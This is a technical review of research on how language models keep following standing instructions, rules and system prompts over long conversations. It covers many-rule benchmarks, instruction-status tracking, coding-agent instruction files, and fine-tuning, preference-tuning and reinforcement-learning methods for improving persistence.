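A user who has banned bullet points may also want short answers and vegetarian recipes, and a developer's system prompt can add a dozen more rules. Mu and colleagues tested how many rules a model can follow in one conversation. They took the system prompt of a real text-adventure game and added between 1 and 20 if-then rules, each requiring the model to reply with particular text under a particular condition. Then they sent messages that triggered the rules one at a time, and a short program checked each reply. A run passed only if the model followed every rule. They ran each model 100 times for each number of rules.

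The five models, from 2024 and early 2025, followed a few rules reasonably well, but all their pass rates approached zero as the number of rules grew. OpenAI's o3-mini, which reasons before it answers, did notably better than GPT-4o. All-or-nothing scoring alone would produce much of this drop, since a model that independently follows each rule 90% of the time would pass only 12% of runs with 20 rules. Each rule also needed its own turn, so conversations grew longer with more rules, and the test can't separate the effect of conversation length from that of the number of rules.

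Twenty rules is more than most prompts contain. Mu and colleagues found an average of 5.1 in the prompts they used from OpenAI's GPT Store and HuggingChat, a free chat service. They counted only rules that a response clearly passes or fails, such as "respond only in English", and left out prompts that had none. Including those prompts would lower the average, though the pages-long prompts of large commercial products probably contain far more than five rules.

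A newer test by Eliav used up to 160 rules. According to *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), the share of flawless replies, which is also an all-or-nothing score, fell almost to zero by 80 rules in all five models, regardless of the rules' position or formatting.

### Separating the number of rules from other kinds of load

In most tests, extra rules also make the task itself harder. Kutomanov cites a coding test in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept lines within 79 characters 97% of the time when that was the only style rule, but only 2% of the time when there were five others. The model may have neglected the rule, or the other rules may have made short lines hard to write.

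Kutomanov designed a test to avoid this problem. The model receives a text of random one-syllable nouns and a list of rules such as "lake -> stone". It has to copy the text, replacing every "lake" with "stone" and leaving words without a rule unchanged. No rule affects what another requires, and a program can determine the correct word at every position. Kutomanov gave GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from July 2024, 2,958 such tasks with 1 to 256 rules and texts of 20 to 10,240 words. Together they contained 642,430 words to replace.

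A statistical model then estimated how five kinds of load affect the odds of a correct replacement:

| Load | Effect on the odds of a correct replacement |
|---|---|
| Number of rules | Each doubling lowers them by about 35% |
| The rule's place in the list | Almost none for the first eight rules, but about 65% lower for rules 65 to 128 than for the first |
| Share of the text's distinct words that have a rule | Small up to about 1 in 16, but a fall of roughly 10,000-fold when every word has one |
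| Length of the text | Little up to about 270 words, then about 80% lower with each doubling |
| Position in the answer | Little at the start, then about 93% lower with each doubling |

The limiting factor is text length near the start of the answer and position further on, so the two effects don't simply add together.

The number of rules matters less here than how often the model has to apply them. With eight rules, GPT-4o mini got about half the replacements right when the text had only eight distinct words, all of which needed replacing. It got nearly all of them right when the text had 64 distinct words, although that text was longer. If the same is true of standing instructions, "I am vegetarian" should add little load to a conversation about tax forms, while a ban on a common word would add some to every sentence.

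In about a third of the tasks, the model lost its place in the text or stopped early, and every later replacement counted as wrong. These errors were much more likely in longer texts, but for a given length and share of words to replace, the number of rules made no difference. Some of the decline in accuracy over the course of the answer may therefore come from copying errors rather than failures to apply the rules.

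Kutomanov summarizes the results as an "instruction capacity" of about 37 or 38 rules at 95% correct, or 18 or 19 when every word needs replacing. The calculation adds up the penalties for every rule in the list, so it doesn't mean that accuracy falls to 95% at the 38th rule. The list affects a single replacement only through its length and the position of the rule being applied. According to the fitted curves, the model would still apply the last of 38 rules almost without error near the start of a short text with few replacements. The capacity may be useful for comparing models, but it isn't a safe limit on the number of rules. Kutomanov has measured only one model so far and sees no reason to assume that others follow the same curves.

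### Why extra preferences seemed to help

In PrefEval, Zhao and colleagues spread a user's preferences on unrelated topics through a conversation, then asked a question to which the first preference applied. When reminded to consider the user's preferences, Claude 3 Sonnet followed the first one more often if the conversation contained more of the others.

This can be consistent with the tests in which extra rules lower scores, because PrefEval scores only one preference, while tests like Eliav's require the model to follow every rule. Harada and colleagues, whose test Kutomanov reviews, report both kinds of score for GPT-4o. When the number of requirements rose from one to ten, the share of individual requirements met fell from 94% to 85%, while the share of replies that met all of them fell from 94% to 21%. If the model missed each requirement independently, 20% of replies would meet all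 ten (0.85¹⁰), so the scoring method accounts for nearly all of the difference between the two declines.

Scoring one target doesn't explain the whole contrast, because GPT-4o's score for individual requirements also fell, by 9 points. The requirements in Harada's test also all restricted the same text, so a word limit, for example, makes it harder to include a required phrase. In PrefEval, a preference about films doesn't restrict a restaurant recommendation, so the extra preferences were unlikely to make the scored one harder to follow.

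Zhao and colleagues conjecture that compliance rose because several preferences together lead the model to treat them as a general constraint and attend more to each one. The reminder may also have contributed, because a conversation with more stated preferences contains more text that matches it. Repeating the test without the reminder, and asking about every preference instead of only the first, would help separate these explanations. The result also needs checking on newer models.

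In conversations of 100 turns, Zhao and colleagues found that adding a preference that conflicted with the tested one increased compliance with the tested one, even more than adding unrelated preferences did. But they always placed the conflicting preference first, so the model did well if it followed the user's latest statement. The extra mention of the topic may also have made the tested preference easier to find. The experiment doesn't show whether a model would correctly drop a preference that the user later contradicts.

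### Instructions that are replaced, revoked or suspended

Yang argues that a model needs to keep track of which instructions are still in force, and gives each instruction one of six statuses:

- **Active:** it applies to the next reply.
- **Superseded:** another instruction has taken its place, permanently or for a limited time.
- **Revoked:** the user has withdrawn it.
- **Expired:** the period it was meant for has ended.
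- **Dormant:** it depends on a condition that isn't currently met.
- **Conflict:** it has lost to an instruction from a source with more authority, such as the system prompt.

Seven kinds of event determine an instruction's status. A user can add, override, revoke or reaffirm an instruction, make a temporary exception to it, or attach a condition to it, and an instruction can also expire. Reaffirming an instruction doesn't change its status, but it tests whether the model mistakes repetition for a conflict.

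One of Yang's examples is a six-turn conversation in which the system prompt forbids quoting internal prices:

| Turn | What the user does | Rules active for the reply |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks for replies in Chinese and results in a table | No internal prices; Chinese; table |
| 2 | Asks for a risk note whenever a price comes up | No internal prices; Chinese; table; risk note if a price comes up |
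| 3 | Asks for English from now on | No internal prices; English; table; risk note if a price comes up |
| 4 | Asks for a paragraph instead of a table, just this once | No internal prices; English; paragraph; risk note if a price comes up |
| 5 | Withdraws the request for risk notes | No internal prices; English; table |
| 6 | Asks for the internal prices | No internal prices; English; table |

By turn 6, the context contains seven instructions, of which three are active. The request for Chinese is superseded, the risk note is revoked, the one-time paragraph has expired, and the system prompt overrides the request for internal prices. A model can't follow all seven, because some of them contradict each other. Following only the most recent instruction would also fail, since the ban on internal prices and the table instruction are two of the oldest. The table instruction is the hardest to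 follow correctly, because the user suspended it at turn 4 without withdrawing it. At turn 5 it applies again, although nobody has mentioned it and the model's latest reply was a paragraph.

A revoked instruction also differs from one with low priority. A model should still follow a low-priority instruction when nothing conflicts with it, but a revoked one should have no effect.

Yang distinguishes two errors. Omission is a failure to follow an active instruction, such as leaving out the table at turn 6. Residue is continued compliance with an instruction that no longer applies, such as adding a risk note at turn 6. A test that checks only active instructions can't detect residue. SEQUOR finds that accuracy recovers when the user replaces a constraint, but its score doesn't check whether the model also keeps following the old one.

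Residue is often impossible to observe. If a user lifts a ban on bullet points and the next reply is in paragraphs, the model may still be following the ban or may have had no reason to write a list. In Yang's own generated conversations, 37.8% of the instructions no longer in force were pure prohibitions of this kind, and the residue score excludes them. The score also doesn't count a reply as residue if it satisfies both the old limit and the new one, such as a 400-word reply after the user raises the limit from 500 words to 800.

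Yang then trained three Qwen3 models to write down the status of each instruction before answering. The largest, with 32 billion parameters, improved most on SysBench, which tests whether models follow a system prompt through five turns. Its score rose from 50.4% to 75.3% on the strictest measure, which counts only the unbroken run of correct replies from the start of a session. It gained an average of 14.7 points on multi-turn scores and 8.6 on single-message scores across all the benchmarks. The smallest model gained about the same on both (6.5 and 6.1 points).

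These results are weak evidence that the models handle changing instructions better. None of the reported scores measures residue separately. The training nearly eliminated the decline in SEQUOR's Tuples regime, but the three constraints in those conversations never change. Yang points out that writing down the statuses also repeats the active instructions near the reply, which should help even when no instruction has changed.

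On MultiChallenge, the trained 32-billion-parameter model scored 50.9%, compared with 57.8% for ImpRIF, a method that trains the same model to handle complex single instructions. Yang's explanation is that tracking changes has little value on MultiChallenge because users never withdraw an instruction. But users don't withdraw instructions in the Tuples regime either, and training the model to track changes helped a great deal there.

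### Long, split and contradictory instruction files

Coding agents, models that edit software projects with some independence, read standing instructions from files in the project. Developers often worry that these files are too long or contradict each other. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, tested these concerns in 1,650 sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The main instruction file told the agent to begin every new or modified function (a named block of code) with the comment "// @tracked". In four sets of sessions without any instruction file, none of 1,669 functions had the comment, so when the agent added it in other sessions, it was responding to the instruction.

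With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the model in most of the sessions, compliance hardly depended on how McMillan arranged the instructions:

| What varied | Share of functions with the comment |
|---|---|
| File length: 25, 100, 250 or 500 lines | 60.0%, 65.2%, 67.7%, 64.0% |
| Place of the rule in a 250-line file, in five steps from top to bottom | 67.7%, 63.2%, 64.0%, 64.0%, 61.8% |
| Number of files: one, two or four | 67.7%, 68.2%, 61.7% |
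| A contradictory rule in a second file: absent or present | 63.7%, 64.1% |

None of these differences was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The data favored no effect by about 10 to 1 for file length and 19 to 1 for the contradictory rule. The evidence against an effect is weaker for position and the number of files, and effects smaller than about 6 points remain possible.

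The file-length result is compatible with the steep declines in many-rule tests, because McMillan scored only one rule and the added lines made few demands that competed with it. Lines of project information are also not equivalent to Kutomanov's replacement rules. If they were, and Sonnet 4.6's compliance fell with the number of rules in the same way as GPT-4o mini's, a file 20 times as long would have lowered compliance from 60% to about 19%.

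The contradictory rule's lack of effect is more surprising. That rule was to keep function bodies clean and put comments only above functions. It was general style advice, while the tracking rule was specific, used the word "MUST" and included a reason, an internal code audit. The agent may have treated the tracking comment as an exception. McMillan cautions that a more direct contradiction, or files much longer than 500 lines, might have an effect.

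The task affected compliance much more than the files did. The agent added the comment to 71.3% of functions when it built an analytics dashboard but only 45.1% when it reorganized an existing sidebar. Compliance also fell within sessions, even though the instructions stayed the same. On average, the odds of compliance fell by 5.6% with each additional function. McMillan noticed this pattern only after looking at the data, and it varied by task. In the dashboard task, compliance in component files, which hold reusable parts of the interface, fell from 98% for the first three functions to 14% from the 16th onward. In a task that added a login system, it fell from 90% to 55% and then recovered to 84%.

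In two-thirds of the sessions with an instruction file, the agent omitted the comment at least once, typically by the fourth function. After that first omission, it still added the comment to 55% of the remaining functions, so in many sessions it had not stopped following the instruction altogether.

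## What instruction-tuning data teaches about persistence

Chat models learn to follow instructions largely from example conversations, so the makeup of those conversations may help explain why they later drop a rule. In supervised fine-tuning, the model reads the conversation so far, c, and training lowers this loss for the example reply:

loss = −[log p(y₁ | c) + log p(y₂ | c, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | c, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

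Here y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the reply, and each p is the probability the model assigns to a token given the text before it. An early rule affects what the model learns only if it makes the example reply easier to predict. Suppose the first message bans bullet points, the tenth asks for a sowing calendar, and the example reply is in paragraphs. Because most such calendars are lists, the model can predict this reply better if it takes the ban into account. If the tenth message instead asks for the capital of France, the ban makes no difference to the reply, so the example teaches little about persistence, however long the conversation is.

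### Short conversations and generic system prompts

Published training data seems to contain few examples in which a rule given early in a conversation changes a late reply. *Beyond Single-Turn* notes that much of the early work on improving language models focused on isolated prompts. Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues (2026), in *TURNWISE*, report that open training recipes, including the fine-tuning data for Ai2's Olmo 3, still consist mainly of single exchanges. They point out that collecting long conversations by hand is expensive and that realistic simulated users are hard to build.

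Even data designed to improve system prompt following has this gap. Mu and colleagues assembled about 151,000 fine-tuning examples for this purpose, but only the 20,000 from WildChat (13%) have more than one turn. They describe the sources with system prompts as single-turn, and they don't list the WildChat examples as having system prompts. If those examples have none, nothing in the dataset shows a system prompt affecting a reply many turns later.

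Adding more real chats would help only a little, because conversations in WildChat average about 2.5 turns. Generated conversations are longer. *ConsistentChat* (Chen, Guan and colleagues, 2025) has about 15,000 conversations with 224,392 messages in total, or seven to eight exchanges each. Graf and colleagues generated conversations with two to eight user messages. SEQUOR's test conversations are much longer, running to 50 turns.

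The system prompts in public datasets are also unlike those in real products. Mu and colleagues found that earlier datasets used a few handwritten prompts or prompts generated from templates. SlimOrca, which they used as a baseline, has generic prompts, such as an instruction to "generate a detailed and long answer". A model can follow an instruction like this without learning to look up a specific rule.

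Li, Zhang and Ye (2026), in *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning*, had GPT-4o rate 1,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of single exchanges, and 1,000 from a set of multi-turn banking conversations. The banking replies scored lower for helpfulness, relevance and clarity. Later turns often drifted from what the user wanted, and some replies ignored the format the user had asked for. Fine-tuning on such replies trains the model to make the same mistakes.

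These observations all concern open data. Few developers have published details of their training data for system prompts, so the data behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini may contain far more long conversations with standing instructions.

### Habits that a standing instruction has to overcome

Preference tuning can teach a model habits of format and length. Graf and colleagues and Mu and colleagues both used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains on pairs of replies with this loss:

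loss = −log σ(β × [r(better) − r(worse)])

r(y) = log π(y | c) − log π₀(y | c)

Here π(y | c) is the probability the model being trained gives the whole reply y, and π₀(y | c) is the probability it gave y before this stage. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β is a positive constant. The loss falls when the better reply becomes more likely relative to the worse one.

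Each pair of replies records which one was judged better, but not why. If the people or models comparing replies tend to choose longer ones, or ones with headings and lists, training makes those features more likely, along with whatever made the replies useful. Model judges are known to favor longer replies, so Graf and colleagues report some length-corrected scores.

A user's standing instruction then has to counteract the habit. Suppose a model would answer a question about vegetables with a list 12% of the time, preference tuning raises this to 50%, and the instruction "never use bullet points" divides the odds of a list by 20 in both cases. With the instruction, the chance of a list is 0.7% before tuning and 4.8% after it. Over ten such answers, the chance of at least one list rises from about 7% to 39%, even though the instruction reduces the odds by the same factor.

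A habit like this causes lapses at any point in a conversation, but it makes compliance decline as the conversation goes on only if something else changes, such as the instruction losing influence or the questions becoming better suited to a list.

This account is plausible, but the experiments below don't test it directly. A controlled test would tune two copies of a model on the same preference pairs, except that in one set the better replies are neither longer nor more heavily formatted than the worse ones. It would then measure how often each copy uses lists when given no instruction about them, and how much the same ban on lists reduces that rate at turn 1 and at turn 20.

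ChatGPT's use of em dashes is the best-known case of a persistent habit. According to heise online's *Sam Altman*, ChatGPT kept using them even when people told it not to in their prompts, and OpenAI knew of the problem but had been unable to solve it. In November 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that ChatGPT "finally does what it's supposed to do" if users ban em dashes in their custom instructions, according to Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Achieves a New Level of Intelligence*.

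In its own, more cautious confirmation, OpenAI said ChatGPT was better at avoiding em dashes if the user explicitly asks for this in custom instructions. The company had not removed them by default. Neither statement included a compliance rate from before or after the change.

The announcement came in the same month as OpenAI's *GPT‑5.1* (2025), which presents that model as better at following instructions, so the improvement may have come with the new model. It isn't clear from the quoted statements whether OpenAI changed the training, the system prompt or something else. *GPT 5.1 Follows Custom Instructions and Glazes* discusses whether the fix was general. A general improvement in following stated preferences would be a good sign for other standing instructions, but a fix for one punctuation mark wouldn't help a user who wants no bullet points. The case also doesn't show that preference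 tuning created the habit, which could have come from an earlier stage of training.

### Ghost Attention

An early attempt to put lasting rules into the training data comes from *Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its open model of that name. Early versions of the chat model tended to forget an instruction such as "act as Napoleon" after a few turns. Meta's researchers responded with a method they called Ghost Attention. Despite the name, it changes the fine-tuning data and leaves the attention calculation as it was:

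1. Take a conversation with several turns and choose an instruction that should hold throughout.
2. Add the instruction to every user message.
3. Have the latest version of the chat model write the final reply, with all these repetitions in its context.
4. Delete the instruction from every user message except the first.
5. Fine-tune the model to produce the same final reply from this shortened conversation.

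The repetitions help the model write a compliant reply, and the training teaches it to write that reply without them. This is a form of context distillation, in which a model learns to behave as if helpful text were still in its context.

Step 5 needs one more adjustment. The final reply follows the instruction, but the earlier replies in the conversation may not, and ordinary fine-tuning would train the model to imitate those too. The researchers therefore counted only the final reply:

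loss = −[m₁ log p₁ + m₂ log p₂ + … + m_N log p_N]

Here pᵢ is the probability of token i given the tokens before it, and N is the number of tokens in the conversation. The weight mᵢ is 1 for tokens in the final reply and 0 for all others. The earlier replies stay in the context, so the model may also learn to follow the first message even when those replies didn't.

The training instructions gave the model a hobby, a language to speak or a public figure to imitate. The researchers combined these at random and shortened the wording half the time, for instance to "Figure: Napoleon". They had Llama 2 itself list the hobbies and figures, so that they would not ask the model to play someone missing from its training data.

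After this training, the model stayed consistent for more than 20 turns, until the conversation filled its context window. It also followed "Always answer with Haiku", a constraint that was not in the training data. In a conversation that began with "Act as Oscar Wilde", attention to the instruction stayed high for longer in the trained model than in the model without this training.

Later evidence makes the 20-turn result look less secure. In the 2024 study of two copies of a model talking to each other, Llama 2 70B drifted from its instructions within eight rounds. It had presumably been trained with Ghost Attention, which Meta applied after the third of five rounds of training on human feedback. The instructions in the 2024 study were more varied, and the other copy often had a competing system prompt. The training may have worked for a few kinds of instruction in cooperative conversations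 without making the model persistent in general.

*Llama 2* also suggests teaching the model to handle instructions that change partway through a conversation. Ghost Attention's data had no such changes, so a model could do well on it by always obeying the first message.

### Training a model on its own reminded answers

Zhao and colleagues used a similar method on Mistral 7B, a small open model, with preferences such as "I don't like jazz". They first had the model answer PrefEval questions with a reminder to consider the user's preference and no other conversation between the preference and the question. They then fine-tuned the model to give the same answers without the reminder. They trained on 16 of PrefEval's 20 topics and tested on the other four.

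Three models were trained on conversations with 0, 5 or 10 unrelated turns between the preference and the question. The example answers for all three came from the same source, so a difference between the models can be attributed to the intervening text.

On the four unseen topics, the tuned model followed preferences without a reminder more often than the original model did when a search found the relevant parts of the conversation and repeated them. Training with 10 intervening turns also carried over to conversations with 70 intervening turns far better than training with fewer did. Training examples can therefore be shorter than the conversations in which the model will need to follow preferences.

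This experiment gives the clearest evidence in this section that distance in the training data affects persistence. The model had written the training answers itself, so it wasn't copying a more capable model. As in the earlier PrefEval tests with reminders, the model could already follow the preference, and the training made it do so without a reminder.

However, the method may have taught something narrower than persistence. In PrefEval, the preference normally comes at the start, and it applies to every question. A model could learn to look for a preference in the first message and use it in every answer, which would work on all four unseen topics. The experiment doesn't show whether the training would help a model follow a ban on bullet points, or a preference stated mid-conversation.

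Zhao and colleagues also found that the tuned model's attention to the preference was up to 4.97% higher while it answered. This is consistent with the model's better compliance, though attention doesn't reliably show how much a piece of text influences the answer.

### Adding longer conversations

Graf and colleagues asked more broadly whether a model answers worse simply because a conversation came first. They took a self-contained request and put up to seven related requests before it, each with a reply from GPT-4. The model answered the final request twice, once after this conversation and once without it, and GPT-4.1 judged which answer was better. If the model does equally well both ways, the answers it gives after the conversation should win about half of the comparisons.

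Most models won fewer than half of their comparisons. Olmo 3 7B scored 38.9%, GPT-5 Chat 40.2% and GPT-5.2 47.6%, while Qwen3 8B scored 53.2%. The judge may have contributed to the low scores by favoring longer answers, because this measure isn't corrected for length and a model might reasonably keep its answers short later in a conversation.

To make training data, Graf and colleagues took single requests and had GPT-4.1 write paraphrases of them or related questions. They stacked these as earlier user messages, with the original request last. Some of their datasets also included conversations in which a model plays the user, who may amend an earlier instruction or ask for clarification. They added these conversations to the training of Olmo 3 7B:

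| Training | Wins against the model's own single-message answers | IFEval | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, original data | 30.1% | 81.3% | 66.7% |
| Fine-tuning, plus 10,000 conversations | 42.9% | 76.7% | 61.4% |
| Preference tuning, single exchanges only | 35.0% | 82.6% | 68.0% |
| Preference tuning, plus 20,000 conversations | 44.2% | 82.8% | 68.0% |

The added conversations raised the win rate by 12.8 points in fine-tuning and 9.2 in preference tuning, and in some runs they made up less than 5% of the preference data. In fine-tuning, they also lowered scores by 4.6 points on IFEval and 5.3 on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge. Graf and colleagues think this is because fine-tuning depends more than preference tuning on the quality of the example replies, and they recommend preference tuning unless a strong model writes the examples.

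In comparisons with GPT-4, fine-tuning raised the model's score on requests made after a conversation from 10.0% to 24.1%, but raised its score on the same requests alone only from 23.9% to 25.1%. Better writing alone therefore doesn't explain the gain. The training almost closed the gap between the two settings, and the model's performance also fell less over the course of the conversation.

But this doesn't test standing instructions, because the last request is self-contained, so a model could ignore everything before it and still win half of the comparisons. Training a model to be less disturbed by earlier turns might even make it less attentive to a rule in the first one. Graf and colleagues' gains therefore show that conversational data improves later answers in general, but not whether it improves persistence.

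Chen and colleagues studied the consistency of the training conversations instead of their length. They sorted real ChatGPT conversations by how well the replies fit the topic and the earlier dialogue. Then they fine-tuned three copies of Llama 3.1 8B, one on about 10,000 consistent conversations, one on as many random ones and one on as many inconsistent ones. On two tests of consistency, the model trained on consistent conversations averaged 6.70 out of 10, compared with 6.55 for the random set and 5.33 for the inconsistent set.

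Training on the inconsistent conversations clearly made the model worse, but probably because they were poor examples in general. The same three models scored 8.04, 7.61 and 6.60 on single-message requests, and 8.03, 7.81 and 6.86 on requests within a conversation. The inconsistent data lowered the single-message score slightly more than the conversation score. If it had specifically taught the model to lose track of earlier turns, we would expect the conversation score to fall more.

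The ConsistentChat dataset is an attempt to build better conversations from the start. A model first writes all the user's messages from a plan for the conversation, such as going from diagnosing a problem to solving it, and then writes all the replies together. This keeps the conversation on topic, but the simulated user can't object to a lapse in the replies, because all the user's messages are written before the first reply.

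Models trained on ConsistentChat scored best for consistency. The paper reports an improvement of 20–30%, which roughly matches the gain over the weakest of the other datasets (20–26%). The gain over the best other dataset for each model was only 3–5%. The model that generated the data was also one of the two judges.

Chen and colleagues motivate their work by showing that models get worse over 12-turn conversations in which the user keeps refining a task. Averaged over the eight models they tested, scores fell from 8.6 at turn 1 to 6.1 at turn 6, returned to 8.4 at turn 7, when a new task began, and fell again to 6.0 by turn 12. The six earlier turns were still in the context at turn 7 but barely lowered the score. The decline therefore seems to come mainly from the requirements that accumulate within each task, which longer training conversations wouldn't necessarily fix.

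More conversational data doesn't always help either. Li, Zhang and Ye fine-tuned two models on Baize, a general set of multi-turn conversations, and had GPT-4o rate their replies on three tests. TopDial is the closest of the three to a standing instruction, because the model has to guide the whole conversation toward a set topic for a user with a given profile. Fine-tuning lowered Llama 3 8B's TopDial score from 7.12 to 6.61 out of 10 and Qwen3 8B's from 7.71 to 7.14, though both models improved on the other two tests. When trained on a selection of 10,000 well-structured conversations instead, Llama 3 scored 7.12 again, but Qwen3 scored only 7.32, still below its original 7.71.

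### Realistic system prompts

Mu and colleagues changed the instructions in the training data, using 1,850 of the real system prompts they had collected. For each prompt, Claude 3.5 Sonnet listed the rules and wrote about ten user messages, half in line with the rules and half in conflict with them. One prompt makes the assistant a duck in Baltimore's harbor that may only quack and describe its actions. A message in line with the rules asks the duck's name, and a conflicting one orders it to speak English. The fine-tuning data was a mix of 151,000 examples that included GPT-4o's replies to 18,497 such messages.

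The preference data had about 30,000 pairs from three sources. In the first, the better reply came from GPT-4o and the worse one from Mistral 7B, which broke the system prompt more often. In the second, the worse reply answered the same question but followed a different system prompt. In the third, the worse reply followed a looser version of the user's constraints.

The second source addresses the problem of trained habits especially well. Both replies may be equally fluent and the same length, and either could be the right one under some system prompt, so the model has to use the prompt in its context to learn which is better.

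### Following a rule in one place but not another

System-IFEval is Mu and colleagues' version of IFEval with the constraints moved into the system prompt. In the comparison version, the constraints come at the start of the user's message, and everything else is the same. The table gives the share of tasks on which the model met every constraint:

| Model | Constraints in the user's message | Constraints in the system prompt |
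|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 | 83.8% | 72.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 77.9% | 66.6% |
| GPT-4o | 84.3% | 78.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 92.1% | 87.9% |
| GPT-4o mini | 79.4% | 77.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 86.4% | 86.0% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned on SlimOrca | 53.4% | 50.9% |
| Llama 3 8B, tuned on the realistic mix | 56.0% | 59.6% |

The first six models, all from 2024, did worse when the constraints were in the system prompt than when they were in the user's message, though the difference was negligible for Gemini 1.5 Pro. Distance can't explain this, because each task is a single exchange and the system prompt comes right before the user's message. The label on the text does differ, and the model has to learn from training how much weight to give that label.

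The last two rows isolate the effect of the data, because both models started from the same base model and were trained on the same number of examples. The realistic mix raised compliance with the system prompt by 8.7 points but compliance with the user's message by only 2.6, so most of the gain was specific to the system prompt.

### Single exchanges can teach resistance to distraction

System-IFEval has no earlier turns, so it can't measure whether a model keeps following a rule as a conversation continues. Another of Mu and colleagues' tests comes closer, with a system prompt that restricts the assistant to one task, followed by 5, 10 or 20 worked examples of an unrelated task, such as translation. In half of the 504 cases, the examples are separate turns with replies already written. The model must follow the system prompt instead of continuing the pattern. The test prompts were not in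 the training data.

| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Rules tested with handwritten messages | Rules tested after distracting examples | System-IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released by Meta | 47.3% | 61.9% | 66.2% |
| Fine-tuned on the realistic mix | 50.6% | 29.2% | 64.3% |
| Preference tuning only | 72.0% | 83.3% | 77.0% |
| Both | 66.9% | 81.0% | 83.8% |

Fine-tuning on realistic system prompts made the model much worse at resisting distraction. Scores also fell for two other Llama models that Meta had already tuned, from 53.6% to 35.3% and from 46.6% to 38.3%. When Mu and colleagues applied the same fine-tuning to four base models, which their developers had not tuned this way, the models scored between 25% and 32%. The fine-tuning may therefore have erased much of what Meta's later training stages had taught, leaving Meta's tuned models with scores close to those that fine-tuning alone would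 have produced.

Preference tuning reversed the loss. With both stages, the small Llama model beat GPT-4o mini on all five of the study's tests. GPT-4o wrote some of the preferred replies and also judged the first two tests, so those scores may have favored models trained to write like it. But scores also rose on System-IFEval, which uses a program to grade replies, and GPT-4o's judgments matched the researchers' labels on 94% of a sample.

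On a test of whether a model protects an access code from attackers, preference tuning alone lowered the score from 55.5% to 46.9%, while fine-tuning raised it to 77.1%. Fine-tuning on examples of correct behavior seems to have helped more against deliberate attacks, and preference tuning on pairs of good and bad replies more against distraction.

### Does single-turn training cause drift?

Researchers often suggest that models drift because they train mostly on single exchanges. Salimi and colleagues, for example, offered this as a reason why open-weight voice agents declined faster. The suggestion combines the claim that adding the right examples improves persistence with the claim that their absence caused the lapses.

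PrefEval's fine-tuning results support the first claim, but only for one small model and one kind of preference. Ghost Attention is weaker evidence, because *Llama 2* doesn't compare it in detail with the same training without the lasting instructions. Even a strong result of this kind wouldn't prove the second claim, because training could compensate for a weakness with another cause, such as attention dilution or the imitation of earlier replies.

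Mu and colleagues' results count against the simplest version of the second claim. They describe the preference pairs and most of the fine-tuning data as single exchanges. The fine-tuning lowered the distraction score from 61.9% to 29.2%, while the preference pairs alone raised it to 83.3%, so the number of turns in the examples can't explain these opposite effects. In Graf and colleagues' study, preference tuning on single exchanges also raised the win rate within conversations, from 30.1% to 35.0%.

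The training method matters as well as the data. Llama 3 8B scored 66.7% on the distraction test after training with DPO. When Mu and colleagues used the same pairs with SimPO, another preference-tuning method, it scored 28.4%. SimPO became unstable at DPO's learning rate, so they had to run it with much smaller updates. A dataset with suitable examples can therefore leave a model almost unchanged if the training is too weak.

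A more defensible claim is that models need training examples in which the right reply depends on text that is easy to neglect. A model might neglect a rule because it is far from the reply, because another pattern competes with it, or because it appears in an unfamiliar place. PrefEval's comparison of 0, 5 and 10 intervening turns suggests that training on examples with turns between the rule and the reply helps with distance. Single-exchange examples can cover the other two causes.

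To properly test the effect of distance, researchers would have to train copies of a current model on the same rules and replies, varying only the number of turns between them, and measure per-turn accuracy on a test like SEQUOR. Yang's training nearly eliminated the decline on SEQUOR, but it also taught the models to write out the active instructions before each reply, so the result doesn't show how much the training conversations would have helped on their own.

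## Rewarding compliance through reinforcement learning

Unlike supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning works on replies that the model writes itself, so it can act on the lapses this particular model makes. For a standing instruction, one step looks roughly like this:

1. Take a stored conversation with a list of the constraints that apply to the next reply. In the garden conversation, the list would contain the ban on bullet points from the first message.
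2. Have the model write the next reply several times, often 16.
3. Check each reply, using programs for constraints like "no bullet points" and a model judge for ones like "suitable for a vegetarian".
4. Combine the results into one reward per reply.
5. Adjust the model so that the better replies become more likely and the worse ones less likely.

Most of the recipes below use group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for the last step. It compares each reply with the others in its group:

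Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of all rewards) / (standard deviation of all rewards)

Here rᵢ is the reward for reply i, and Aᵢ determines how strongly the update favors or discourages that reply. If 4 of 16 replies comply and receive a reward of 1 while the rest receive 0, Aᵢ is +1.73 for each compliant reply and −0.58 for each of the others. If all 16 comply, or none do, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that conversation.

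### Paying for each constraint or only for all

The per-constraint and all-or-nothing scores can both serve as rewards, but *Rubrics to Tokens* (2026) describes a weakness of each. The all-or-nothing reward can be too sparse. If a model independently meets each of 20 constraints 80% of the time, about 83% of groups of 16 replies will contain no reply that meets all 20. The per-constraint reward is ambiguous, because a reply that breaks the ban on bullet points can get the same reward as one that runs over a word limit.

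The per-constraint reward can also be too lenient toward a forgotten standing instruction, since a reply that meets nine new requests and breaks one old rule gets 0.9. With GRPO, this leniency matters when the replies in a group differ in several ways. A reply that breaks the old rule but meets two constraints that most others miss can then score above average, and the update makes the whole reply more likely, including the violation. If the replies differ only in whether they follow the old rule, rewards of 0.9 and 1 lead to the same update as rewards of 0 and 1, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels the size of the gap.

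*Rubrics to Tokens* compares the all-or-nothing and per-constraint rewards on three small models and four tests. The all-or-nothing reward gave the higher main score in 9 of 12 comparisons. Three of the tests also report the share of individual constraints met, and the all-or-nothing reward scored higher on that measure in 6 of 9 comparisons, although the per-constraint reward targets it directly. The gaps were largest for Llama 3.2 3B, whose training became unstable with the per-constraint reward. On AdvancedIF, which includes long conversations, the scores for the two rewards never differed by more than 1.3 points.

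The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the company Reflection, found that for prompts with about 22 criteria each, the all-or-nothing reward produced more fully correct replies than averaging the criteria or mixing the two rewards. This matches what He and colleagues found when they trained on criteria like those in AdvancedIF.

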